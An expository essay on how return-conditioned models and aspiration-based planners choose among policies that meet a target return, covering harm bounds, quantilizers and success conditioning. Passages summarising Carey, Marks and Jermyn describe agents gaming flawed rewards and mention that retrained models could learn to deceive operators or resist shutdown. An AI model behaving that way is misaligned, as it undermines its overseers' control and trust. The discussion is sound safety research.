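# Choosing among policies that reach a target return: training data or a planner's explicit criteria

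## Why many policies reach the same target return

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. Most work in the field aims at agents that collect as much reward as possible, but some agents instead have to reach a given amount, the target return. Many ways of acting can add up to the same amount, a few of them perhaps destructive, so the agent needs a selection rule that determines which one it carries out. A return-conditioned model learns from records of past behaviour, and its choice depends on what was common in those records. An aspiration-based planner predicts the consequences of its actions and chooses by criteria its designers wrote down, such as low variance or few side effects.

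### The basic terms

The usual mathematical model of a task made up of successive choices is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state and takes an action. The state contains everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. Chance and the action together determine the next state and the reward, which may be negative. An episode, such as one game or one delivery round, runs from a starting state to a terminal state, where the agent stops. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Under some policies, the agent always takes the same action in a given state.

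The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, call the analogous sum the Total and do not assume that more of it is better. In one of their examples, an agent should buy exactly ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any proportion, for at most one euro apiece, so buying eleven would be a mistake.

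When outcomes depend on chance, the same policy can produce different returns in different episodes. Its expected return is the average of the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. To calculate this average in advance, the agent needs a world model, a representation that predicts the probability of each outcome of each action. An agent without one has to learn from trial and error or from records of earlier episodes.

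### Few policies at the maximum, many below it

Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. An agent at home wants apples from a market. It can walk, which always gets it there. It can take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings it home with nothing. Or it can stay at home. At the market it buys either one pack of three apples or two packs.

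The agent can average at most six apples, and the only policy that does so is to always walk and buy two packs. If the target is instead an average of three apples, the agent can always walk and buy one pack. It can also stay at home on half of all days and walk and buy two packs on the others. Or it can take public transport and, if it arrives, toss a coin to decide between one pack and two, for an average of 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. Infinitely many other combinations also average three apples.

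Counting dimensions makes the contrast precise. Three numbers describe any policy in this example: the probability w of walking, the probability b of taking public transport (the remainder is the probability of staying at home), and the probability q of buying two packs on arrival. The policies therefore fill a region of three-dimensional space, and the expected number of apples is

(w + 2b/3) × (3 + 3q).

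This expression equals six only at the single point where w and q are both 1. Setting it equal to three gives one equation in three unknowns, whose solutions form a two-dimensional surface. If any average between 2.5 and 3.5 is acceptable, the successful policies fill a three-dimensional region.

The same pattern holds in larger tasks. If the space of policies has D dimensions, the policies with one exact expected return typically form a set of dimension D−1, and the policies with returns in an acceptable interval form a set of dimension D. For example, a task with 1,000 states and five actions in each has D = 4,000, because four probabilities per state determine the fifth. The policies that reach an exact target in that task typically form a set of dimension 3,999.

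Requiring the maximum return usually rules out nearly all policies. In every state it can reach, a maximizing policy can give probability only to actions with the highest expected return from there on, so it has no choice where a single action is best. More than one policy can still reach the maximum if several actions tie for best, or if there are states a maximizing policy never enters, since its choices there don't affect the return.

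The policies that reach an exact target return form a surface with no volume, so a policy drawn at random from the whole space would almost certainly miss the target. If the target is an interval, the policies that reach it fill a volume, and the agent can meet it without finely adjusting its probabilities. A little leeway does no harm in most everyday tasks.

Dima and colleagues count the freedom to choose among successful policies as an advantage of goals that do not require a maximum, because designers can use it to improve safety. This seems correct but incomplete. A large set of successful policies can include bad policies as well as good ones, so it is not necessarily safer than a small one. The value of this freedom depends on what selects the policy.

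### Two selection rules

The first rule grew out of an attempt to simplify reinforcement learning. Ordinary methods predict how much reward an action will bring. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2019) proposed the reverse, taking the desired reward as input and producing an action as output. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) turned this proposal into a working algorithm in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent treats each recorded stretch of behaviour as a correct demonstration of how to obtain the return it obtained. Learning to act then becomes supervised learning, in which a program learns to reproduce known answers.

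The program learns how to choose among policies with the same return from its demonstrations. Schmidhuber describes a video game in which two equally long paths lead left and right around an obstacle. If the past episodes contain both, the program may learn to go left half the time. That split comes from the mix of episodes, and nobody chose it on its merits. If nine in ten of the matching episodes had gone left, a program that learned them faithfully would go left nine times in ten.

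Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) gave the idea its best-known form in *Decision Transformer*. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, on sequences of states, actions and returns still to come. The user enters a target return, and after every step the program subtracts the reward already received. When Chen and colleagues varied the target widely, the agent's actual returns were highly correlated with it on every task they tried. Users can therefore raise or lower the return by changing the target, at least on those video games and simulated robots. The purpose was not to limit returns, however, and *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the normal use as setting the input to the maximum reward.

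The second rule has a precedent in economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that no person or firm can do the calculations that full maximization demands, and he replaced the goal of finding the best outcome with that of finding a satisfactory one. A man selling his house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory, and he can take the first such offer without working out the best possible offer. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon recalled that he had named this way of choosing satisficing and had taken the idea of an aspiration level, the standard that an option has to meet, from psychology.

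Simon saw that several options may be satisfactory at once, and his rule was to take the first one found. A chess player who discovers a forced mate plays it without worrying whether another move also mates. Which mate the player finds depends on the order of the search, and Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict that order. The order hardly matters here, since one mate is as good as another, but it matters a good deal when satisfactory options differ in ways that the standard leaves out.

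SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, applies aspirations to artificial agents. Simon wanted to spare decision-makers impossible calculations, whereas SatisfIA's researchers worry that maximizing an objective is unsafe unless it perfectly matches what people want. Their planners also have a narrower goal than Simon's satisficer, which accepts any return at or above a threshold. Heitzig points out that a satisficer could still maximize. In his basic design, the expected return must equal the target.

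The planner uses its world model to work out which actions keep the target within reach, then chooses among them using secondary criteria, which are measures other than the target. This replaces Simon's rule of taking the first satisfactory option. Dima and colleagues discuss several criteria that should steer an agent towards conservative behaviour. Someone has to think of and define each criterion, which the data-based rule does not require.

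### In every episode or on average

A target return can apply to each episode or to the average over many episodes. The per-episode target is stricter. If the target is three apples, an agent that buys exactly three every day meets both versions, but an agent that stays home on half of all days and buys six on the others meets only the average target.

Sometimes no policy can meet the stricter target. If public transport were the only way to the market, the agent could not guarantee three apples on any given day. An average target is easier to guarantee. Heitzig shows that an agent with a correct world model can reach any average between the lowest and highest expected return by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities, between the policy that minimizes the expected return and the one that maximizes it. He gives this as a proof that a solution exists and warns against using it. For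 example, an agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial global mean temperature could get the expected temperature exactly right by choosing at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

Better algorithms still have milder versions of the problem. In another of Heitzig's examples, the agent can buy either no apple or one apple on each of two days, and the target is an average of one apple in total. Buying only on the first day would guarantee exactly one. The basic form of his planner can instead decide by coin toss each day, which gives zero, one or two apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the average is correct but half of the episodes miss the target.

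Heitzig and Dima and colleagues both describe the Decision Transformer, a return-conditioned model, as aiming at an expected return. That description fits what a user may hope for better than it fits the training data, where each episode is labeled with the return it actually produced, luck included. Srivastava and colleagues state that the input to their program "is not an expected value".

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example from a gambling task with three actions, each equally common in the training data. One action always returns 1. Another returns 1 half of the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Of the episodes with a return of exactly 1, two thirds came from the safe action and one third from winning gambles on the bad action. A model that imitates those episodes will choose the bad action a third of the time, for an average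 return of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17. More data does not help, because the losing gambles never appear among the episodes with a return of 1.

The difficulty disappears if actions have certain outcomes, because repeating the actions that once produced a return produces it again. For uncertain environments, Schmidhuber had already suggested using estimates of expected reward as the input. Paster and colleagues group episodes so that group membership is independent of luck, then train the model on each group's average return. Either change makes the target an average. It also allows gambles whose average return matches the target, which training on actual returns may have excluded.

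### A delivery example

In this invented example, a delivery service has records of 1,000 runs, each following one of five policies. The return is the number of parcels delivered, and the target is 10. The records also list damage, in arbitrary units, but damage does not affect the return.

| Policy | Recorded runs | Parcels per run | Damage per run | 10 in every run? | 10 on average? |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|---|
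| A: usual route | 760 | 10 | 1 | yes | yes |
| B: careful route | 39 | 10 | 0 | yes | yes |
| C: gamble | 100 | 20 or 0, with equal chance | 0 | no | yes |
| D: shortcut | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | yes | yes |
| E: idling | 100 | 0 | 0 | no | no |

Policies A, B and D meet the target of 10 parcels in every run. If an average of 10 is enough, C also meets it, and so does any random mixture of the four. If every run must deliver 10, a mixture can include only A, B and D. Idling is harmless, but it misses the target under either requirement.

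No run of C ended with 10 parcels, so a search of the records for runs with a return of 10 finds none of C's runs. But a planner that computes averages accepts C unless a secondary criterion, such as low variance, counts against it.

The example is untypical because none of the five policies averages more than 10 parcels, so four of them tie for the maximum, and an agent that maximized parcels would face the same choice. But many policies can also reach a target below the maximum. With an average target of 8, the agent could idle on one run in five and fill the other four with any mixture of A, B, C and D.

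Average damage over all the records is 1.76 per run. The 760 ordinary runs contribute 0.76 of that, and the single shortcut, one run in a thousand, contributes the other 1.00, which is more than half. The shortcut has the same parcel count as the careful route, so a selection rule can't use the return to keep the shortcut rare. It must use either the fact that drivers took the shortcut only once, or a prediction of the damage and a criterion that counts it.

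## Letting the training data choose

In the delivery example, a return-conditioned model rarely takes the shortcut because drivers rarely took it. The strength of this protection depends mostly on the average harm in the recorded episodes and the share of those episodes that ended with the requested return.

### Reweighting by Bayes' rule

The recorded episodes can come from many people with different habits, but it is convenient to treat them as the work of a single data policy. Write p(a | s) for the probability that this policy takes action a in state s. The bar means "given", and the state includes everything that has happened so far in the episode. A return-conditioned model has to learn something narrower, namely how probable a was among the episodes that passed through s and ended with return r. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information,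 this is

p(a | s, r) = p(a | s) × P(r | s, a) / P(r | s).

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive the formula for return-conditioned models in general. The fraction is the chance of ending with r after taking action a in state s, divided by the overall chance of ending with r from s. An action that doubles the chance of r becomes twice as probable as it was in the data, and an action that makes r impossible gets probability zero. If an action doesn't change the chance of r, it keeps the probability it had in the data.

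The model only learns to predict the recorded actions, and no part of the program calculates this fraction. But with enough data and a flexible enough model, the best possible predictions are the ones in the formula. The type of network matters less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a comparison in which a small network without a transformer matched the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated movement tasks.

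We can apply the formula to the delivery records by treating the choice among the five policies as one action at the start of the run. Of the 1,000 runs, 800 ended with exactly 10 parcels, so P(10) is 0.8.

| Policy | Share of the data | Chance of exactly 10 parcels | Factor | Share after conditioning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: usual route | 76% | 1 | 1.25 | 95% |
| B: careful route | 3.9% | 1 | 1.25 | 4.9% |
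| C: gamble | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| D: shortcut | 0.1% | 1 | 1.25 | 0.125% |
| E: idling | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Conditioning raises expected damage per run from 1.76 in the data to 0.95 × 1 + 0.00125 × 1,000 = 2.2, because it shifts probability from the gamble and the idling, which do no damage, to policies that do some.

Conditioning never changes the odds between two episodes with the same return, so the usual route remains 760 times as common as the shortcut. Conditioning therefore favors neither the shortcut nor the careful route, even though the careful route delivers as many parcels and damages nothing.

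Real drivers make many choices in a run, and the model applies the formula at each one. If the outcome of every action is certain, the probabilities of the conditioned choices multiply to give exactly the distribution of whole episodes in the table. If outcomes depend partly on chance, the selected episodes also reflect good luck, which the model cannot reproduce by copying the actions.

### Closeness to the data is also a criterion

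KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Let p be the distribution of episodes in the data and q some other distribution. For an episode τ, p(τ) and q(τ) are its probabilities under each. The divergence of q from p is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(τ) log [q(τ) / p(τ)],

with the sum over all episodes. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it becomes large when q often produces episodes that are rare under p. If q produces an episode that never occurs under p, the divergence is infinite.

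Now suppose that every episode under q has return r. Many distributions satisfy this condition, and the conditional distribution p(τ | r) is one of them. For an episode with return r, p(τ | r) = p(τ)/P(r), so p(τ) can be replaced in the formula by P(r) × p(τ | r). The logarithm then splits into two parts:

D(q‖p) = D(q‖p(· | r)) − log P(r).

The last term is the same for every q. The term before it is never negative, and it is zero only if q is the conditional distribution. Among all distributions over episodes with return r, the conditional distribution therefore has the least KL divergence from the data, which is −log P(r). This is a standard result. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper on storing uncertain readings of scanned text, gives a short proof of it to justify keeping the original relative probabilities of the readings the database retains.

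In the delivery example, the least divergence is −log 0.8, or 0.22 with natural logarithms. Always taking the usual route would give 0.27, the careful route 3.24, and the shortcut 6.91. By this measure, the careful route is a large departure from the data only because few drivers took it.

So a return-conditioned model does use a secondary criterion, although no one has to write it down. Among the ways to reach the target, it follows the mixture closest to recorded behaviour. The people who assemble the records determine its details, whether or not they mean to. If they doubled the number of careful runs, they would double the odds that the model takes the careful route rather than the usual one.

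### A bound on unmeasured harm

Closeness to the data limits harm even if nobody knows what the harm is. Let h(τ) be the harm in an episode, and assume that it is never negative. The expected harm after conditioning is the total over episodes with return r, rescaled:

E[h | r] = Σ p(τ) h(τ) / P(r), with the sum over episodes with return r.

Adding the remaining episodes to the sum can only increase it, and the sum over all episodes is the data's average harm. Therefore

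E[h | r] ≤ E[h] / P(r).

In the delivery example, the right-hand side is 1.76/0.8 = 2.2, which equals the expected damage after conditioning. The bound is tight because all the damage occurred in runs with 10 parcels. If each gambling run had also done 5 units of damage, the data's average would be 2.26 and the bound 2.825, but the conditioned model's average would still be 2.2.

The same inequality applies to the probability of any event, since h can be 1 in episodes where the event occurs and 0 elsewhere. If 80% of the recorded episodes reached the target, a disaster that happened in one recorded episode in a million can happen in at most 1.25 episodes in a million. If only one recorded episode in a thousand reached the target, the limit rises to one in a thousand.

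If a target is rare in the training data, the protection can disappear entirely. Suppose the shortcut had delivered 12 parcels instead of 10, and no other run had delivered 12. A model asked for 12 would then take the shortcut every time and do 1,000 units of damage per run. The data policy would be the same and the bound would still hold, but its value would be 1,760, which is more than the actual damage.

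The logarithm of the factor 1/P(r) is also the least possible KL divergence. Asking for a more unusual return therefore requires a larger departure from the data and weakens the limit on harm.

Jessica Taylor derived this type of bound for an agent she called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people would take, ranks the actions by expected usefulness and chooses at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so if cost is never negative, the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. *New paper* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015) gives the examples of choosing from the top 10%, which has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and from the top 1%, which has at most 100 times. A return-conditioned model keeps the episodes with return r instead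 of the highest-ranked ones, so P(r) replaces q in the bound.

Taylor also showed that no other strategy under the same cost limit achieves more expected usefulness. Similarly, any distribution that always reaches the target return r has to make some episode at least 1/P(r) times as likely as it is in the data, or its probabilities would not add up to one. If the harm lies in that episode, it grows by the same factor. A designer who knows nothing about which episodes are harmful therefore can't find a better guarantee than the conditional distribution gives. Always taking the careful route looks safer only to someone who knows about the damage. If the hidden harm lay on the careful route, always taking it would multiply that harm by 25.6, whereas conditioning would multiply it by 1.25.

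The bound depends on the assumption that harm is never negative. Suppose that the 80% of runs with 10 parcels each did 100 units of hidden harm and the other 20% each did 400 units of hidden good. The average harm over the data would be zero, because 0.8 × 100 equals 0.2 × 400, but conditioning on 10 parcels would select only the harmful runs, with 100 units of harm each. The bound still holds if good isn't subtracted from harm. The average harm is then 80 units, and the bound is 80/0.8 = 100. Counted this way, the harm from ordinary human activity could be very large.

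Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves a general version. He splits true performance into an explicit reward, which the agent receives, and an implicit reward, which the designer failed to specify. The demonstrations show only that the implicit reward is at least −k on average. If the implicit reward is never positive, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. If it can be arbitrarily positive or negative, the only strategy with any guarantee is to imitate the demonstrations without selection. That result is discouraging for agents with broad influence, whose actions can have large effects of both kinds, but it matters less for an agent like a delivery van.

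Repetition also weakens the bound when harm depends on a pattern across several episodes, such as ten vans blocking the same street on the same day. Over ten independent runs with P(r) = 0.8, a particular pattern can become 1.25 to the tenth power, or about 9.3, times as likely as it was. If damage only adds up from run to run, the average per run still stays within the limit. MIRI listed repeated games among the cases that quantilizers handle badly.

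All of this applies to episodes drawn from the conditional distribution. A trained model only approximates that distribution and can depart from it if data are scarce, if chance affects outcomes, or if situations arise that are missing from the training data.

### What conditioning on success optimizes

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies how the same operation affects performance. He divides episodes into successes and failures and trains the new policy to imitate the actions in the successes. His results apply to a target return if an episode counts as a success when its return is exactly r.

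Many reinforcement learning methods limit how much a policy may change in one update, because old data predict its performance poorly once its behaviour is very different. The policies within this limit form a trust region, and engineers usually choose its size. Russo proves that success conditioning exactly solves a trust-region problem, although its users do not set one up. It gives the largest predicted improvement in the success rate among all policies within a certain χ² (chi-squared) divergence of the data policy, and the data alone determine this limit. At a single state, the χ² divergence is the average, under the data policy, of the squared relative change in each action's probability.

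The proof uses two quantities for each action: x, the relative change in the action's probability, and y, the relative difference between the action's success rate and the average success rate in that state. The predicted improvement, as a fraction of the current success rate, is the average of xy. For a given average of x², this is greatest when x is proportional to y. By Bayes' rule, x equals y for the conditioned policy, so that policy attains the maximum.

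Because x equals y, the averages of xy, x² and y² are also equal. Russo calls the average of y² the action-influence. It measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success under the data policy. His identity is therefore that, in every state, the relative improvement, the size of the change in policy and the action-influence are equal. For a whole task, he adds these numbers over the states that successful episodes visit. The true success rate improves at least as much as the identity predicts, so exact conditioning never makes success less likely.

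A choice between two slot-machine arms shows how small the improvement can be. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the data policy pulls each half of the time. The worse arm produces 49.5% of the successes and the better arm 50.5%, so conditioning on success makes these the new probabilities of pulling each arm. Each probability changes by 1% of its old value, so the action-influence is 0.01² = 0.0001. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so conditioning closes only 1% of the gap.

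This caution has safety advantages. Russo points out that when exact conditioning fails, it leaves the policy almost unchanged, so comparing the new policy with the old one reveals the failure without any new trials. Many other methods can fail by moving confidently towards actions that the data contain little information about.

Russo also compares how far a rare action's probability can rise within a trust region of fixed size. If the data policy takes the action with probability δ, a limit on χ² divergence allows a probability of the order of √δ, while a limit on the KL divergence of the new policy from the data policy allows one of the order of 1/log(1/δ). For an action with a probability of one in a million, these are 0.001 and about 0.07, ignoring constants that depend on the size of the region. Conditioning is stricter still when success is common, because it can multiply an action's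 probability by at most one over the success rate in that state. With a success rate of 0.8, the one-in-a-million action rises to at most 1.25 in a million.

None of this conflicts with the earlier result about KL divergence, which came from comparing distributions that reach the target in every episode. Russo compares policies that may still fail.

The improvement in Russo's theorem is in success as the designers define it, and harm that this definition leaves out can rise at the same time. In the delivery example, the success rate rises from 0.8 to 1, and the relative gain, the χ² divergence and the action-influence all equal 0.25. Expected damage also rises by a quarter, from 1.76 to 2.2. For a single choice, the change in expected harm equals the covariance between an action's success rate and its harm, divided by the average success rate. Here that change is 0.352/0.8 = 0.44. Harm rises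 if more successful actions tend to be more harmful and falls if they tend to be less harmful, and nothing in the training procedure favours either case.

### Why human data might carry human values

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Sam Marks argued that agents trained to generate typical behaviour have safety advantages over most other reinforcement learning agents. He compared two ways of producing a picture of a cat. If a program adjusts an image to maximise a classifier's confidence that it shows a cat, the result is a strange collage of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model, which learns to produce new examples resembling its training data, produces a normal picture when given the caption "cat". Marks wanted the equivalent for actions, a normal-looking world that also scores well, and proposed conditioning a model of human behaviour on a high reward to get it. He presented his arguments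 as sketches that deserved experiments.

The simplest advantage is that a model that learns from records does not act during training, so it cannot cause accidents then. An agent that learns by trial and error, by contrast, may break vases before it has learned that its movements break them. Other methods that learn entirely from records share this advantage.

Marks's vase example also shows how data can reflect values that a reward function omits. People doing household tasks generally avoid knocking over vases, even if no one has told them to and the score does not count vases. If no vase breaks in the human data, a model of those data is unlikely to break one, whatever score the user requests. By the cost bound, if the average harm in the data is zero, the expected harm after conditioning is at most zero divided by P(r), which is zero even for a very rare target. The guarantee is strongest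 where human behaviour was uniform, and a real model approaches it only as far as its predictions are accurate.

For the same reason, Marks expected less novel behaviour of every kind. An agent that imitates people is less likely to discover how to exploit a flaw in its scoring system, to deceive its operators or to resist being turned off, but it is also less likely to discover a better way of doing the task. He expected such agents to perform about as well as the best humans in the data.

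Carey tested part of this idea before Marks wrote, with quantilizers that imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. He gave each agent a reward that differed from what he wanted. In a game where a car must climb out of a valley to a finishing line, the reward was displacement to the right. For a one-legged hopping robot, it was forward lean. In a pinball game, it was the ordinary score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey wanted the agents to avoid this trick. He used 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations for the three tasks, respectively.

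Agents that maximized the explicit reward exploited it in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents by the true measure in every game. A quantilizer that used the top 1% was also clearly better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations on the hopping task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The experiments therefore give Marks good support on the danger of maximizing a flawed reward, but much weaker support for the idea that selecting high returns improves on ordinary human behaviour.

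### Retraining on the model's own episodes

Marks saw being limited to human performance as a serious disadvantage and considered a way around it. After learning from people, the model acts, and its own episodes are added to the training data, so over time it imitates a mixture of human behaviour and its own past behaviour. Marks warned that if this continued for long enough, the model could come to treat breaking vases, exploiting the score or deceiving people as both normal and highly rewarded.

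The effect of repeated conditioning depends on whether the target is fixed or rises. With a fixed target, Marks noted, the agent resembles a satisficer. In the delivery example, one round of conditioning on 10 parcels leaves only runs with 10 parcels, and further rounds change nothing, so expected damage stays at 2.2. Marks was more interested in a target that rises with performance, such as the 95th percentile of the rewards so far. Each round then keeps about the top 5% of episodes and can make some of them 20 times as likely. Although each step is cautious, the bound on harm weakens exponentially with the number of rounds. After three rounds, some episodes can be 20³, or 8,000, times as likely as in the human data.

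A more aggressive option is to weight each episode by the exponential of its reward. This is the same as maximizing reward with a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. A very high reward can then make an unlikely episode common. Marks was more nervous about this method's safety because it behaves more like an optimizer.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated success conditioning eventually reaches an optimal policy for a broad class of tasks. In the two-armed example, one round hardly changes the policy, since it multiplies the odds of pulling the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. But after 230 rounds, the policy pulls that arm more than 99% of the time.

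The limit is optimal only among the actions that the initial policy sometimes took. Exact conditioning can make a rare action common, but an action with probability zero stays at zero. If the human data contained no broken vases and the model were perfect, retraining alone would not introduce any. But real models are imperfect, and designers often add random exploration to help them improve. Model errors or exploration can give a new action a small probability, which retraining can then increase.

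Marks hoped that bad behaviour would appear slowly enough for people to notice it and give negative feedback. A simple calculation partly supports this. Suppose a new behaviour starts with a probability of one in a million and succeeds twice as often as the alternatives, so that each round of exact conditioning doubles its odds. Its probability is still only about one in a thousand after 10 rounds, but it reaches 1% after 13 or 14 and 50% after about 20. People who inspect a few hundred episodes per round would have only a handful of rounds between the first clear signs of the behaviour and the point where it dominates.

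He also suggested keeping the original human episodes at a fixed share of the training data, perhaps half. This helps less if the target is beyond what people usually achieve. Suppose 5% of the human episodes reach it, and all of the model's own episodes do. Then about 95% of the episodes that reach the target come from the model, even though half of the data is human.

Marks raised further doubts about his own case. Harmful behaviour may be close to acceptable behaviour in the model's representations, and if so, it could appear suddenly. A model may also act in unfamiliar ways when it receives unfamiliar inputs. A capable model could still develop its own aims and hide them, even if it was trained on human behaviour.

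### More power, more danger

Adam Jermyn is less hopeful in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. He argues that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a generative model of human actions and keep the best samples. Without any selection, the result is about as safe and as capable as a random well-meaning person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry. Stronger selection produces more capable behaviour by reaching episodes that are less likely under the human distribution, which also weakens the safety guarantee. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

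Besides the weaker bound, Jermyn worries that strong selection could lead a model to imitate more dangerous kinds of agents. A model asked for excellent biological research might imitate a capable biologist at her best, but it might instead imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist, if that was among the possibilities it had learned. Jermyn also objects that finding a one-in-a-million output by sampling takes about a million attempts.

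The objection about compute mostly doesn't apply to a return-conditioned model. Its training episodes are labeled with their returns, so it can produce an unusual return on request without generating and discarding a million attempts. Marks made a similar point in a comment on the post, saying that if the data includes rewards, one can build a quantilizer by conditioning on a reward in the top 5%. He conceded that Jermyn's setting, a language model trained on text without rewards, may be more realistic.

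For text of that kind, the share of the data that meets the condition can be extremely small. Ryan Carey, in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), treats a language model that continues a prompt as a quantilizer with q equal to the probability that a human would have written the prompt. A long or unusual prompt makes q tiny, which makes the guarantee very weak.

Jermyn's central objection still applies to target returns, but its strength depends on the target. A request for 10 parcels, which 80% of the runs delivered, adds little capability and raises the bound on harm by only a quarter. A request that only one record in a million satisfied raises that bound a millionfold. The data-based rule is therefore more reassuring when people already achieve what the user wants than when the request exceeds normal human performance.

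Another commenter replied that Jermyn had chosen the wrong comparison. Quantilizers are supposed to be safer than agents that do not start from a generative model, when the training data are safe and weak selection is enough, but they need not be safer than the generative model itself. The reply is fair, and Carey's games support it, since the agents that maximized reward did worst in all three. The commenter expected the loss of safety from selection to matter less than the possibility that the training data are unsafe to begin with.

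Another comment was that the guarantee requires an upper limit on an action's hidden damage, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. Strictly, the inequality requires only that the average damage in the data be finite and that no large hidden benefits offset it. But a limit would help in practice, because without one no finite set of records can establish the average. If the single shortcut had been missing from the delivery records, the estimated average damage would have been 0.76 instead of 1.76, and the other 999 runs would not have revealed the mistake.

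Marks and Jermyn also disagreed about gradual improvement. Marks suggested asking only for the work of a fairly good biologist and letting retraining raise the standard the model associates with "fairly good", though he did not know whether this would be safer. Jermyn thought this approach might avoid a sudden jump from imitating people to imitating a deceptive AI, and he preferred it to asking for superhuman work directly. But it did not reassure him much, because he found it plausible that a continuous series of small changes leads from a median human to a very dangerous model.

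## Choosing by explicit criteria with a planner

An aspiration-based planner ignores how often drivers took each route. One part of its procedure keeps the expected return at the target, and Heitzig proves that this part works if the world model is correct. Another part chooses among the actions that keep the target achievable. The proof holds for almost any rule designers use to make this choice, so it does not show that the rule is safe.

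### Keeping the target within reach

Before an episode starts, the planner calculates the highest and lowest expected return it could obtain from every state. It begins with the terminal states, where no further reward can come, and works backwards. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and let r be the expected reward on the way. The highest expected return after taking a in s is

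Qmax(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + Vmax(s′)], with the sum over possible next states,

and Vmax(s) is the largest of these values over all actions. Taking the smallest values instead gives Qmin and Vmin. The range from Vmin(s) to Vmax(s) is the feasibility interval of the state, and the range from Qmin(s, a) to Qmax(s, a) is the feasibility interval of the action.

During the episode, the planner keeps a running aspiration, the expected return it still has to collect. At the start this equals the target. In each state, the planner then does the following:

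1. It gives every action an aspiration of its own. If the current aspiration lies inside the action's feasibility interval, the action simply takes it over. If not, the action gets the nearest end of its interval.
2. It picks two candidate actions, one with an aspiration at or below the current one and one with an aspiration at or above it.
3. It draws one of the two at random, with probabilities that make their average aspiration equal the current one.
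4. It carries out the action and observes the next state.
5. It sets the new aspiration at the same relative position in the next state's interval as the old one had in the action's interval. An aspiration a quarter of the way up stays a quarter of the way up.

The planner takes the upper candidate with probability (e − e₁)/(e₂ − e₁), where e is the current aspiration and e₁ and e₂ are the aspirations of the lower and upper candidates. If e₁ and e₂ both equal e, any probability works, and Heitzig uses one half.

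### One shopping trip

In Heitzig's market example, buying one pack gives three apples and buying two gives six, so the feasibility interval at the market runs from 3 to 6. Public transport gets the agent there two thirds of the time, so the interval for taking it runs from 2 to 4. Suppose the target is an average of 2.5 apples.

| Action at home | Feasibility interval | Aspiration |
|---|---|---:|
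| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 to 0 | 0 |

If the candidates are staying at home and public transport, the planner takes public transport for certain, because that action's aspiration already equals the target. The aspiration of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the agent reaches the market, its new aspiration is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It meets this aspiration by buying two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. If the agent ends up back at home, its aspiration drops to zero. The average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

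The planner raises its aspiration at the market, after the lucky outcome, because returns there must make up for the days when the agent comes home with nothing. A Decision Transformer with a target of 2.5 would still have 2.5 as its input at the market, since it has received no apples to subtract.

The planner could instead pick staying at home and walking as its candidates. It would then walk with probability 5/6. If it walks, it arrives with an aspiration of 3 and buys one pack.

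| Candidates | No apples | Three apples | Six apples | Average | Variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay, walk | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Stay, public transport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.5 | 4.25 |

Both pairs meet the target exactly, yet the second gives more than three times the variance.

Walking also shows a weakness of the method. Its aspiration had to move up from 2.5 to 3, the bottom of its interval, so the agent then has to buy as little as possible. More generally, once an aspiration sits at the end of an interval, the planner behaves for the rest of the episode exactly like an agent that minimizes or maximizes the return. Heitzig suggests computing the intervals from two more moderate policies instead of the extreme ones, which would make extreme behaviour rarer but narrow the range of targets.

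### Why the average comes out right

Heitzig's theorem states that the expected return equals the target if the target lies in the feasibility interval of the starting state and the world model predicts the transitions correctly. The theorem also assumes that the number of states is finite and that no state can be revisited. The second assumption is mild, since a state can include the time.

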